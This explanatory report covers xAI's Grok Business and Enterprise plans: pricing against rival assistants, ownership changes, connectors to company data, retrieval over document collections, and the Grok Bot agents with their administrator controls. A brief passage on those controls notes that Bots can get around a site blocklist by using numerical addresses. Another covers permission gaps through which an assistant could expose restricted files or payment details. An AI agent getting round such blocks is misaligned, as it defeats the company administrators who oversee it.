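# Grok Business and Grok Enterprise: xAI's plans for companies

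## What are Grok Business and Grok Enterprise, and who sells them?

Grok Business and Grok Enterprise are subscription plans that give companies and other organisations access to Grok, an AI chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Like ChatGPT or Claude, Grok answers questions, drafts text, writes code and searches documents. xAI's *Introducing Grok Business and Grok Enterprise* (2025) announced both plans on 30 December 2025, the day they went on sale. Grok Business is for small and medium-sized teams, which can sign up on xAI's website without talking to a salesperson. Larger organisations negotiate for Grok Enterprise. They can also pay extra for Enterprise Vault, which keeps their content on separate infrastructure and encrypts it with keys they control.

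Until then Grok had been mostly a product for individuals. Consumer Grok first appeared in November 2023, and people use it on grok.com, in phone apps and on the social network X, which xAI also owns. Social Media Today, citing a securities filing by SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, reported about 117 million monthly Grok users and about 1.9 million paying subscribers to SuperGrok, a set of plans for individuals. The monthly figure is generous, because SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) counts anyone who used Grok at least once in 30 days.

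### What each plan includes

xAI sells Grok Business by the seat, which is the right of one named person to use the plan, at a monthly price. Administrators buy seats, invite colleagues, set permissions and watch usage in the console, a website that xAI runs for this purpose. Single sign-on (SSO) lets employees log in to Grok through their employer's own login system, the identity provider, as they do for their other services. SCIM, which xAI markets as Directory Sync, is a standard by which an employer's staff directory automatically creates, changes and removes accounts in other services. A connector is a link that lets Grok read, and sometimes change, data in another service such as Google Drive.

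The table sets out the offer as it stood at launch.

| | Grok Business | Grok Enterprise | Enterprise Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended customer | Small and medium-sized teams | Larger organisations | Enterprise customers that want isolation |
| How to buy it | Self-service on the website | Through xAI's sales team | As a paid addition to Enterprise |
| Published price | $30 per seat per month | None | None |
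| Main contents | Team management, one bill, usage statistics, Google Drive search, restricted sharing links | Everything in Business, plus custom SSO, SCIM, and further audit and security controls | Separate data plane, application-level encryption, customer-managed encryption keys |

The data plane is the part of a service that stores and processes customers' content, as opposed to the part that manages accounts and settings. A customer-managed encryption key (CMEK) is a key that xAI's system uses but the customer controls and can withdraw.

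xAI's own price list invites a misreading here, because the Vault features appear in the Enterprise column, below the words "Add on Vault Features". VentureBeat reported at launch that xAI offers Vault as an add-on, and only to Enterprise customers. An organisation that buys Enterprise alone therefore does not get the separate data plane. Its content passes through what xAI calls "the shared consumer stack", a multi-tenant system, in which many customers use the same infrastructure and software keeps them apart.

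Grok Business and Grok Enterprise are similar plans. SpaceX's filing defines both as access to Grok models and related tools for internal work, with Business for small-to-medium teams and Enterprise for enterprise organisations. In the launch post, xAI treated Enterprise as a tier of Grok Business, which it described as suitable for companies of any size. Staff get much the same assistant on either plan, and according to VentureBeat, the new tiers came with Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Heavy. Enterprise customers pay mostly for administrative controls. VentureBeat lists two that xAI's post does not mention by name: domain verification, by which a company proves that it owns its web and email address, and custom roles, which let it decide what different groups of employees may do.

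Most of this was ordinary by the end of 2025. Techzine's *Is Grok enterprise ready?*, an assessment from the time of the launch, found the arrangement "similar in every way" to the business versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Techzine and VentureBeat both picked out Vault as the part that sets Grok apart, but these were not independent judgments, since Techzine took the comparison from VentureBeat. VentureBeat also wrote that Vault mirrors the encryption and regional storage in OpenAI's enterprise product. If so, Vault was new mainly because xAI sold isolation as a separate item. Techzine also saw a disadvantage for xAI, which has no office software of its own, whereas Google can put its Gemini assistant inside the documents and email that its customers already use.

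### A seat is not the API

Companies could already buy Grok in other forms before December 2025. In October 2024, xAI opened an application programming interface (API), which lets a company's own software send text to Grok's models and receive answers. xAI also won a $200 million contract from the US Department of Defense in July 2025. Some firms used Grok through other companies' products, such as the coding tool GitHub Copilot. The new plans added a ready-made chatbot that ordinary companies could give their staff.

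The two products also charge differently. A seat costs the same each month however much its holder uses it, up to the plan's usage limits. (xAI promised business customers its "highest rate limits", which implies that limits exist.) An API customer pays by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one, for what the model reads and writes. When xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, Axios' *Scoop* gave its price as $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. At those rates, $30, the launch price of one Business seat for a month, would buy 15 million input tokens or 5 million output tokens. An employee who asks a chatbot a few questions a day is unlikely to use that many, but a program that works through a company's whole archive of contracts might do so in an afternoon.

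The customer's work differs too. A company that uses the API has to build something, such as a help desk tool or a feature in its own app, and decide who may log in and what the tool may access. With seats, xAI supplies the website, the accounts and the console. Many companies want both. A report that a firm "uses Grok" can mean that it uses the API, that it buys seats, or only that its employees have consumer accounts.

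### Why companies pay for a work version

Any employee with a browser can use consumer Grok, so a company would buy a business plan more for what comes with the chatbot than for the chatbot itself.

Grok Business puts a team on one bill and shows administrators how much each person uses the service. If twenty employees have personal subscriptions instead, the company has to process twenty separate card payments and expense claims, and it can't easily tell which subscriptions are worth renewing.

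Control of accounts matters more, because a personal account belongs to the employee. If she uploads a draft contract to it and then leaves for a competitor, the draft and every conversation about it stay in her account, which her former employer can't open or close. Under a work plan, the employer decides who has a seat and can take it back. SSO and SCIM make this practical in a large organisation because the staff directory already records who has joined and left, so administrators don't have to repeat each change by hand in Grok.

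When an employee signs up alone, the contract is only between that person and xAI. A company that buys the plan becomes the customer and can hold xAI to written terms on what happens to the company's data. The most common worry is that a provider may use customers' text to train later models, and that confidential material could in principle appear in answers to strangers. In its launch post, xAI promised "no training on it, ever". Techzine pointed out that rival business products make the same promise, which suggests that buyers had come to expect it.

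Contracts of this sort do not cover the product's reputation, however. The plans went on sale just as users of X were getting consumer Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and of children. VentureBeat wrote that xAI's tools met business expectations "on paper" but that association with Grok could still hurt a company's brand.

### What xAI said would come next

xAI presented the launch as a beginning. For the "coming months" it promised three improvements:

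- more connections to the apps that companies use, so that Grok could draw on more of a customer's own information
- "advanced and customizable agents" for each business, an agent being a program that uses a model to carry out a task of several steps instead of answering a single question
- better ways to share work and collaborate

At launch, xAI offered only limited features in each of these areas. Google Drive was the only connector it named. Grok could plan and run several queries itself to search large collections of documents, such as the files that lawyers examine before a merger, but xAI offered no agent that customers could customize. Users could share a conversation by sending colleagues a link that only the chosen recipients could open. xAI gave no dates, named no further apps and did not say what customers would be able to change about an agent, which leaves it many ways to keep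 its promises and makes it hard to hold to any particular version of them.

### The seller and its names

The company that sells the plans has changed owners once since the launch and changed its name twice. Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with 11 researchers. xAI acquired X, which Musk also controlled, effective 28 March 2025, so when Grok Business launched, the company selling this confidential workplace assistant also ran a public social network.

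SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, then bought xAI. SpaceX says the merger took effect on 2 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites people familiar with the deal, who said it valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX now reports Grok, X and its AI data centres together as one business segment.

SpaceX shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol SPCX on 12 June 2026 (Gioino, 2026). To list its shares, SpaceX had to publish figures on Grok's users and xAI's finances that a private company can keep to itself, and these help anyone trying to judge the business plans. SpaceX told investors before the sale that Musk would still control the outcome of shareholder votes, through a class of shares that carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board.

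Four days after the listing, SpaceX committed to buying Cursor, a popular AI coding assistant from the San Francisco start-up Anysphere. In April it had secured the right to either buy the company for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the two to work together, and WTOP (2026) reported in June that it had chosen to buy. The purchase took effect on 14 August 2026, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Some earlier coverage treated the purchase as already complete. In July, for instance, about five weeks before the deal closed, Axios described Grok 4.5 as xAI's first release since acquiring Cursor.

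Cursor already had a large following among professional programmers, while Advisor Perspectives describes xAI's AI business as having limited adoption among companies and a history of job cuts and reorganisations. WTOP saw access to Cursor's customers as a likely part of the attraction. SpaceX was prepared to spend $60 billion on the purchase, almost a quarter of the value that the February merger had put on all of xAI, including X.

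The name changes came alongside these deals. In May 2026 Musk said that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company, and the US trademark office (USPTO, 2026) records an application for the name SPACEXAI on 6 May. The company's X account announced the official change on 6 July, as Moon (2026) reports in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

The name SpaceXAI lasted about three months. President Trump had begun to press for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and on 4 October a user of X asked Musk about changing SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. Musk replied, "Yes, we will make that change," as Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reported the same day. On 10 October Musk posted a screenshot in which the company's account was named SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to 每日经济新闻's *SpaceXAI官方账号更名* (2026), a brief report in a Chinese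 business newspaper. By late October the terms of service gave the company's name as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, of Austin, Texas.

The three names belong to one seller, and xAI, the name on the launch announcement, is the simplest one to use for any date. On 12 October, two days after the account changed its name, the company added a package called The X Subscription to what it sells. *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a single charge for Grok, Cursor, a paid account on X and Grok Bot, xAI's product for creating agents that carry out tasks on their own cloud computers.

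## What does a $30 seat buy, and how does the price compare?

At launch, $30 a month gave one employee access to Grok on the web, in the phone apps and on X, and a place in a workspace shared with colleagues. TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* noted that staff could share a conversation only with teammates who also had a licence. Administrators could watch the team's use in real time, which xAI recommended as a way to check that the plan was worth having.

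xAI was less exact about how much use the $30 covered. Its launch post gave no numbers for the "highest rate limits" it promised, a rate limit being a cap on how much a person can ask of the service in a given time. A buyer had no way to work out whether a seat would last an analyst all day or run dry by lunch. The post named no models either. TestingCatalog and TechRadar's *Elon Musk goes all-in on SMBs with new Grok Enterprise and Business* gave the same three as VentureBeat: Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Heavy. Grok 4 Heavy sets several agents to work on the same problem, which makes it much more expensive to run.

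### SuperGrok and SuperGrok Heavy

Some $30 seats probably lacked one or more of the three models, because xAI sold two kinds of team licence. *License & User Management*, xAI's guide for administrators, last updated in May 2026, calls them SuperGrok and SuperGrok Heavy. SuperGrok is standard business access with "enhanced quotas and features", and SuperGrok Heavy is for "demanding workloads". An administrator buys licences of either type in the console and assigns each one to a person. The administrator can reassign a licence later, so a team could pass one Heavy licence to whoever had the most demanding work that month. Cancelling takes a few days, and xAI refunds what it considers eligible.

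The guide lists no price for either type of licence, but the advertised $30 must be for SuperGrok, the standard one. The nearest published figure for Heavy is the price for individuals. Metronome, a billing software company, lists the personal SuperGrok Heavy plan at $300 a month, ten times the price of personal SuperGrok, and lists Grok 4 Heavy as a feature of the $300 plan but not the $30 one. If team licences followed the same pattern, the launch reports described what a company could buy across the whole plan, and an ordinary seat came without the strongest model. A team that wanted Grok 4 Heavy had reason to ask about this before paying.

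### The same price as a personal subscription

Personal SuperGrok also cost $30 a month, so xAI charged nothing extra for team features such as the shared workspace and the console, at least to customers who paid monthly. According to TechRadar, OpenAI charged $30 for ChatGPT Business, the same as Grok Business, but only $20 for its personal plan, ChatGPT Plus, which was $10 less than SuperGrok.

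Annual billing changes the comparison a little. Metronome lists personal SuperGrok at $300 a year, or $25 a month. Twenty of these subscriptions would cost $6,000 a year, compared with $7,200 for twenty Business seats at $30 a month. The extra $1,200 a year is a modest price for being able to close an employee's account when they leave.

### What rivals charged at launch

Launch coverage disagreed about competitors' prices. VentureBeat listed ChatGPT Team and Claude Team at $25 per seat per month, which made Grok look more expensive, while TechRadar wrote that $30 matched ChatGPT Business. ChatGPT Team and ChatGPT Business are the same product, and VentureBeat was using a name that was four months out of date. OpenAI renamed the product from Team to Business on 29 August 2025, according to its FAQ page *ChatGPT Business*.

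The difference almost certainly comes from billing. TechRadar noted that ChatGPT was cheaper with annual billing, and a $5 discount for paying by the year would produce both figures. OpenAI's later prices have the same $5 gap. Anthropic's do too, so VentureBeat's $25 for Claude was probably also an annual rate, though neither report confirms this. xAI had therefore matched its main rival's monthly price, and only a company willing to commit for a year could save money by choosing ChatGPT.

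Google's price was harder to compare because Gemini came with Workspace, Google's package of email, documents and storage, which started at $14 a month according to VentureBeat. TechRadar listed Gemini's business plans at $14 and $21, and took the gap between those prices and Grok's $30 as a sign that Musk was aiming at OpenAI rather than Google. A firm whose Workspace plan included Gemini already had an assistant, so the whole $30 for Grok was new spending.

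For a company of 20 people, seats at $30 a month cost $7,200 a year, and seats at $25 cost $6,000. The difference is $60 per person per year, which is small enough that a preference for one assistant over another would outweigh it. Workspace at $14 would cost $3,360 a year, with email included.

Heavy licences affect the bill far more than the choice of supplier does. If three of the 20 people need one, and teams pay the same $300 a month as individuals, the bill is 17 × $30 plus 3 × $300, or $1,410 a month ($16,920 a year). Those three people cost more than the other 17 combined, and each adds $3,240 a year compared with a $30 seat.

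### New models at the old price

xAI kept the price at $30 per user per month through the first half of 2026 while adding features to the seat. By June, when the plan page was headed "SpaceXAI for Business", the seat included Grok 4.3, the image and video generator Imagine, voice conversations, connectors to more services, and the version of Grok Build that programmers run from a command line. Business customers also got domain verification and "advanced audit and security controls", which had been limited to Enterprise at launch. xAI had weakened its promise about limits from "highest" to "increased", and it still gave no numbers.

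xAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor, in July (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*), and Grok 4.7 on 21 September. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) described Grok 4.7 as the company's most capable language model to date. The basic API price is the same for all three, and a faster version of Grok 4.7 costs twice as much.

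### Grok Bot and the first meter

Grok Bot, which xAI began selling in August 2026, added a charge for usage to the subscription price. Its agents keep working after the employee has turned to something else, so the number of people on a plan is a poor guide to how much computing the agents will use. According to *Grok Bot pricing 2026* (Kharisma, 2026), in the week of the launch teams paid $120 per seat per month through Cursor's Premium plan, individuals paid $200 per month through Cursor Ultra, and SuperGrok Heavy subscribers got it at no extra charge. Each subscription included a weekly allowance, the size of which xAI did not publish, and xAI charged for any tokens the agents used beyond it.

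Kharisma works for eesel, which sells a competing assistant for customer support, and so has an interest in making the usage charges look alarming. But the important details come from xAI's own documents, which stated that Grok Bot had no spending cap of its own yet and that neither members nor administrators could choose a cheaper model for it. Kharisma also quotes an early tester who liked the product and had used more tokens that month than in the previous five years. That is one enthusiast's experience, but it shows why a fixed monthly price was hard to offer.

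### The X Subscription

In October xAI rebuilt its price list around The X Subscription. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) sets out five levels for individuals: Free, Plus at $8 a month, Premium at $30, Super at $100 and Ultra at $200. Teams can buy the top three at the same prices per seat. (A reader of the price documents should know that Cursor has since changed its name. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported on 30 November that it is now called Grok Build, like the xAI coding assistant that already existed.)

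A new team still starts at $30 a seat, and the seat includes much more than it did a year earlier. xAI says Premium replaces three subscriptions that cost $90 together, which matches the separate prices of $30 for SuperGrok, $20 for Cursor Pro and $40 for X Premium+. A software firm saves money if its developers were already paying for Cursor, but an accountancy practice that only wants a chatbot pays the same as before for a bundle that adds a coding tool and ad-free X, which it doesn't need.

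The Premium seat comes with SSO, an Enterprise feature at launch. SCIM and payment by invoice still require an Enterprise contract, for which xAI publishes no price. (The 42 cents it offered US government agencies is no guide to what a company would pay.)

Each paid seat has a weekly pool of usage that the employee can draw on in Grok or Cursor. Cursor's *Team Pricing* says the pool covers Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5. A Super seat has 3.75 times the pool of a Premium seat for 3.3 times the price. An Ultra seat has 12.5 times the pool of a Premium seat for 6.7 times the price, so a dollar spent on Ultra buys nearly twice as much usage as one spent on Premium.

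It is unclear how much usage that is, because xAI's *Pricing* expresses every pool as a multiple of the $8 Plus plan's pool without giving that pool's size. Outsiders therefore can't check xAI's statement that each new level gives more usage per dollar than the comparable plan before it. OpenAI is no more specific. It tells customers that the usage included in its larger seats has no single dollar equivalent because it depends on the model and the task.

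xAI says existing SuperGrok, Cursor and X Premium subscribers can keep their plan, price and features, but it does not list Grok Business. A team that signed up under the original Grok Business plan may want to ask xAI to confirm in writing whether it can do the same.

### How the price compares now

OpenAI has cut its prices since Grok Business went on sale. In late October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview* listed a Standard seat at $25 on monthly billing and $20 on annual billing, and a Premium seat with five times the usage. Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?* lists identical prices for Claude, and a Premium seat with five times the per-session usage of a Standard one.

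| | xAI team seats | ChatGPT Business | Claude Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic seat, billed monthly | $30 | $25 | $25 |
| Basic seat, billed annually | None on xAI's price page | $20 a month | $20 a month |
| Larger seats, billed monthly | $100 or $200 | $125 | $125 |
| Usage in a larger seat, compared with a basic one | 3.75 or 12.5 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| 20 basic seats for a year | $7,200 | $6,000, or $4,800 on annual billing | $6,000, or $4,800 on annual billing |

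xAI matched ChatGPT's monthly price in December 2025 and is now 20 percent above it. The bundled coding tool doesn't explain the gap, since both rivals include one as well, Codex with ChatGPT and Claude Code with Claude. Against annual billing the gap is wider, at $2,400 a year for 20 people. xAI may offer an annual discount of its own: Cursor's *Members, Roles, and Seat Types* advertises 20 percent off for yearly payment, which would bring a Premium seat to $24. But the instructions send customers to Cursor's older billing site, and the announcement of the new plans mentions only monthly prices, so a buyer should confirm the discount before counting on it.

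The price order changes for heavy users. If three of the 20 people take xAI's Super seats, the team pays $9,720 a year, while the equivalent mix of Standard and Premium seats at OpenAI or Anthropic costs $9,600 on monthly billing. With three Ultra seats, the team pays xAI $13,320, which is $3,600 less than it would have paid with three Heavy licences at $300. A buyer can't tell from these prices which supplier provides more work for the money, because the multiples compare each company's seats with its own basic seat, and nobody has published the basic allowances in a common unit.

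The plans also set different limits on team size. OpenAI and Anthropic both require at least two paid seats, so a monthly plan from either costs at least $50, while an xAI team needs only one paying member. OpenAI has capped new Business subscriptions at 200 seats since August 2026, and Anthropic caps Team at 150. Larger customers of either company need an enterprise plan.

### Budgeting for a metered product

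With flat seats, a finance department could work out the bill by multiplying the number of people by $30, and the supplier carried the risk that some of them would use far more than others. That worked well enough while people typed questions and read the answers, but agents made the differences in usage too big. Cursor ran into this problem before SpaceX bought it. Its teams used to get 250 requests a month to Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and paid 8 cents for each one beyond that. *Updates to Teams pricing* (Truell, 2025) announced a switch to charges based on actual use, because one difficult prompt could consume ten times as many tokens as a simple one.

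Under The X Subscription, an employee who uses up the weekly pool can wait for the next week or continue on credit the company has bought in advance. Cursor says administrators can buy credit in single amounts or have it refill automatically. They can also set a monthly limit on extra spending for the whole team, and a lower one for any member. Extra use stops when the credit runs out or the team reaches its limit. This is safer for the buyer than Cursor's older team plans, which switch extra use on by default and bill for it afterwards. It should also close the gap that Kharisma found in August, since the limit applies to Grok models and Grok Bot draws on the same pool.

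A budget now needs a minimum and a maximum. Twenty Premium seats with a $400 monthly limit on extra use will cost between $7,200 and $12,000 a year, before tax. If the company turns on automatic refills and sets no limit, the bill has no maximum. If it buys no credit, the bill stays at $7,200, but a developer who uses up her pool on Wednesday has to wait until it refreshes.

The pool doesn't cover models from other companies, which developers can select inside Cursor. xAI bills these from the first request at the maker's list price, in most cases with a surcharge of 25 cents per million tokens. Two employees on identical seats can therefore produce very different bills, depending on which models they choose. API use is also separate from the pool.

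xAI's own testing gives an idea of the amounts. On CursorBench 4.0, a set of tasks developed by Cursor, Grok 4.7 cost an average of $4.69 per task, as Deutscher reported. At that rate, $30 of credit would pay for six tasks. An ordinary question to the chatbot costs a tiny fraction of this, so most office staff may never notice the meter. A developer who hands work to agents all day will. Moving her from Premium to Super costs another $70 a month, the price of about 15 such tasks, and if she regularly buys more than that in credit, the larger seat is probably cheaper.

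Each person also has a separate usage pool. If 17 people barely use theirs and three run out every week, the company pays for extra use while most of what it has bought expires. Only Enterprise customers can share one pool across the team. Smaller companies have to match seats to people instead, which is fairly easy because one team can mix all the levels. An upgrade takes effect at once for a proportional charge, and a downgrade takes effect at the end of the billing period. Administrators who never use the assistant can hold a free seat. A sensible buyer would start everyone on Premium, set a low limit on extra spending, and check usage after a month or two before paying for anything larger.

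## What can Grok read and do inside a company's systems?

When Grok Business went on sale, Google Drive was the only company system xAI had connected to it. By November 2026, Grok could also send email, change customer records in Salesforce and, through Grok Bot, work in a web browser signed in as an employee.

### Google Drive, from set-up to answer

xAI's *Google Drive Integration with Grok*, the guide to the launch version, starts with the administrator. She opens the console, adds Google Drive to the team and enters the company's Google domain. She chooses whether everyone may use the connector or only certain people, then signs in with her own Google account and approves the access. The sign-in uses OAuth, a standard way to let one service into another without handing over a password.

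Grok then indexes the files that the administrator's account can open. An index is a searchable record of what the files contain, along with details such as their names, owners and dates. With it, Grok doesn't have to open thousands of documents each time somebody asks a question. Employees can also connect their own Drives so that Grok can search their private files for them.

An employee can now ask what the staff handbook says about remote work without attaching the handbook or knowing where it is. Grok searches the index, leaves out any file she doesn't have permission to open in Drive, and answers from the rest. The answer links to the source documents. xAI also promised previews of the quoted text, with the relevant sections highlighted, so she can check the answer without reading the whole handbook.

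TestingCatalog reported three limits at launch, and all three match xAI's guide. Grok checked Drive for changes about once an hour, indexed only the first 128 MB of any larger file, and could read files but not edit them. Few text documents come near 128 MB, but Outlook mailbox archives, which are among the supported formats, often do.

The hourly check matters most for permissions. Grok picked up permission changes in the same hourly check as file changes, although xAI told customers that permissions are "always enforced". An employee who lost access to a document at 10:05 might have been able to search it until 11:00.

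### Who can find the salary file?

Suppose the personnel department keeps a spreadsheet of everyone's pay in Drive and gives access to one manager, Priya. Tom, who works for her, asks Grok what the other engineers earn.

Grok can find the spreadsheet only if the administrator's account can open it, because otherwise the team's index doesn't include it. If the spreadsheet is in the index, only Tom's lack of permission keeps the figures from him. When he asks, Grok leaves the file out and answers from something else, such as a general pay policy, or finds nothing. Priya can ask the same question and get the figures, with a link to the spreadsheet.

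xAI's guide includes a promise that files a user can't view are "never indexed or returned". Tom is relying on the second half. The first half can't be literally true of an index that serves a whole team and starts from the administrator's files, because it will contain documents that some of the team may not open. The promise also covers files, and xAI describes no further check on text that Grok has already written. If Priya sends Tom a link to her conversation, he can presumably read the figures in it.

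If the personnel department mistakenly saved the spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff, Drive's rules would let Tom read it, so Grok would use it to answer him. The file would be just as open without Grok, but Tom would have to know it existed or stumble on it. Many badly shared files stay private in practice because nobody looks for them. With Grok, an innocent question about pay bands could bring up the spreadsheet.

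The administrator had few ways to prevent this at launch. xAI offered no rule for excluding a folder, so she could only correct the sharing in Drive or connect an account that could see less. A company would be wise to check for files open to everyone before it turns on any such tool. Enforcing Drive's permissions is still useful, and some products don't do it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that one way of connecting Drive to its Amazon Quick assistant ignores those permissions, so anyone who can use the resulting knowledge base can search every file in it.

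### Projects, Collections and the data room

Grok's Projects feature is for jobs that rely mainly on one large store of documents. For example, when a company is for sale, the buyer's lawyers review a data room, a collection of contracts, accounts and other records that may contain thousands of documents. Projects uses the Collections API, which also powered the Drive index. xAI released the API to developers on 22 December 2025, eight days before the business plans.

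xAI's *Grok Collections API* (2025) describes a system for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages first and the model then writes an answer from them. The software extracts the text of each file, including text in scanned pages, and tries to preserve the layout of tables. It divides the text into passages and calculates an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.

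With semantic search, a lawyer who asks what happens if the company changes hands can find a clause about "the acquisition of a majority of the shares", even though it has almost no words in common with her question. Keyword search works better for finding an exact reference such as "clause 14.2(b)". Collections can run both searches and merge the results, which xAI recommends for the highest accuracy.

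Contracts pose another difficulty because their termination clauses look much alike. With xAI's *Collections*, customers can add a document's title to every passage taken from it, so that each clause includes the name of its contract. The standard limits are 100 MB per file, 100,000 files and 100 GB in total, and xAI may raise them on request.

xAI's *Collections Search Tool* includes a worked example in which Grok uses Tesla's financial filings to work out how many consumer vehicles the company made in 2024 and 2025. Grok ran 13 searches, starting with annual totals and moving on to single quarters, and arrived at 2,993,443. The figure looks more exact than it is. Grok had added a precise total for 2024 to "approximately 1,220,000" for the first nine months of 2025, although it did point out that the last quarter was missing. Its citations identified the two files but no pages, which leaves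 a lot of checking to whoever has to sign off the number. The job also used 383,265 input tokens. At Grok 4.7's basic API price that is about 77 cents, before any discount for text the system had already processed.

xAI tested the system against its rivals when it released it. On finance questions Grok 4.1 Fast scored 93.0 percent, against 85.9 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 84.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. On legal questions it scored 73.9 percent and came slightly behind Google, at 74.5. The legal set had 128 questions, so the difference is about one question. A lawyer should care more that all three systems got over a quarter of the answers wrong. Those models are now a year old and their successors are stronger, but xAI's own figures from the month of the launch did not support leaving a data room to Grok unchecked.

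A file that someone uploads to a collection is a copy, and xAI describes no way for it to keep the original's Drive permissions, so the team has to decide who should see the collection as a whole.

### Connectors that can write

On 6 May 2026 xAI released a much larger set of connectors, a little over four months after promising more. xAI's *Connectors in web, iOS, and Android* (2026) lists SharePoint, Outlook, OneDrive, Google Workspace, Notion, GitHub and Linear, which software teams use to track their work. By October xAI had added Microsoft Teams, Salesforce and a catalogue of other services, including Box, Canva and S&P Global.

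Many of these connectors can write as well as read. Grok can send an email from Outlook, add a meeting to a calendar, edit a Notion page or create a task in Linear. For Gmail, xAI asks for the wider permission only if the customer enables writing.

xAI also replaced the Drive connection. According to xAI's *Google Drive*, Grok can now create files, organise folders and move files to the trash. The new version reads Drive in real time through the employee's own Google account, and xAI says it stores none of the files. That removes the hourly delay and the shared index. In the salary example, Google would now refuse Tom's request for the spreadsheet, provided that the personnel department had set the sharing correctly.

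xAI has gone further into Google's territory with SpaceXAI's *Grok for Google Workspace*, a free add-on that puts Grok in a sidebar in Docs, Sheets and Slides. Techzine had counted xAI's absence from office software as a weakness at launch, and this partly makes up for it. The add-on asks for permission to see, edit, create and delete all of a user's Google Docs documents, which is a lot to grant for help with one letter.

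A company can connect its own software to Grok through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI assistants to tools and data. The company runs an MCP server, a program that gives Grok a list of available actions, such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund". If the list contains only look-ups, Grok can't change anything through that server. According to xAI's *Connectors*, the server must be reachable over the public internet, if necessary through a tunnelling service. A firm that connects an internal database this way therefore has to secure a new point of access to it.

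Consumer users can add connectors themselves, but on the business plans a team administrator must first add each one in the console. According to xAI's *Connector Management*, only people with permission to change the team's settings can do this. Employees then sign in with their own accounts. The administrator can later restrict a connector or remove it for everyone.

### Two ways into SharePoint

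SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company documents, needs more preparation. Grok still keeps an index of SharePoint content, and the administrator has to decide how the indexing software will access it.

xAI's *SharePoint* recommends delegated permissions, under which the indexing software signs in as a user and can read whatever that user can. xAI advises creating an account for the purpose and giving it access only to the sites that Grok should search. The alternative is application-level permissions. Here the software has an identity of its own, and the administrator picks the permitted sites from a list.

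xAI prefers the delegated method, which needs no extra configuration in Microsoft's Azure portal. Its safety depends on the administrator following the advice about a special account. If she is in a hurry and connects her own, Grok will index everything she can see. The list of sites takes a little more work, but it starts empty and is easier to check a year later. With either method, xAI says Grok checks the permissions of the person asking on every request, so a wide index should not by itself show Tom the salary file.

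Grok can write to SharePoint for an employee only after the team administrator enables the feature, a Microsoft administrator approves a separate application, and the employee opts in. It can then upload new files and overwrite existing ones.

xAI is inconsistent about the index. In one part of the document it describes a background process that indexes content so that searches are quick, and in another it says Grok indexes content only when it needs to answer a question. A customer with strict rules about copies should plan for the background process. xAI says it deletes the whole index if the administrator removes the connector.

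### Grok Bot

Grok uses a connector when an employee asks for something in a chat, whereas Grok Bot can keep working for hours after the employee has closed their laptop. xAI opened Grok Bot to Enterprise customers on 3 September, about three weeks after its launch.

An employee creates a Bot for a particular job and messages it as she would a colleague. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) gives examples from inside the company, such as a Bot that processes invoices from Gmail and another that updates sales records after a call. Bots can click through websites as a person does, so they can work in software that has no connector. An employee can demonstrate a task once, and the Bot saves the steps as a routine to repeat.

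xAI's guide for administrators, *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*, states that each user has one cloud computer, which all of that user's Bots share. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) states instead that each Bot has its own. The guide's account is more likely to be right, because it matches the August announcement and xAI bases its security advice on it. Each computer is a virtual machine designed to keep one user's work separate from another's. A single user's Bots aren't separated in this way, so if she signs one of them in to her bank, the others can use the session too.

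A new Bot can't access any account until the employee signs it in or connects an app. In most cases, it then acts under her name and with no more access than she has. xAI keeps connector credentials off the cloud computer and fills in saved passwords without showing them to the model. But in the app's own chats, a Bot can see the number and security code of a saved payment card.

Colleagues can also share a Team Bot. Any files, apps and secrets its owner adds are available in every teammate's chat with it, so adding something to the bot is much like putting it in an open Drive folder.

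### What administrators can control

xAI presented the September release as the one that gave companies access, network and audit controls. Most of them are only for Enterprise customers, as the table shows.

| Control | Self-serve team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Turn Grok Bot off for everyone | No, and it is normally on from the start | Yes, and it is off until an administrator enables it |
| Limit which sites Bots can reach | No | Yes, but all sites are open until an administrator sets a policy |
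| Make a check of risky actions compulsory | No | Yes, but not compulsory by default |
| See a log of administrative changes | No | Yes |
| Record what Bots do | No | Yes, but off by default |
| Stop Bots running commands on employees' own computers | Yes | Yes |

By default, a company's list of permitted sites doesn't cover most connected apps. xAI's *Grok Bot security* explains that the list applies to the cloud computer, while Bots reach most of those apps through Cursor's servers. To apply the list to them, an administrator has to turn on a second setting. Blocking a connector doesn't block the app's website either. According to xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ*, Bots can still open Salesforce in a browser when a company blocks the Salesforce connector, so the company has to block both the connector and the site.

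Administrators can instead block up to 50 sites, but xAI calls this "best effort, not a security boundary". A Bot can get around the block by using a site's numerical address.

xAI keeps two records for audits. The audit log covers events such as the creation of a Bot or a change in who may use it. Action Recording, which xAI keeps for 90 days, covers what Bots did, including the commands they ran and the web pages they visited. It shows that a Bot sent a message and when, but not what the message said.

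### When the assistant can act

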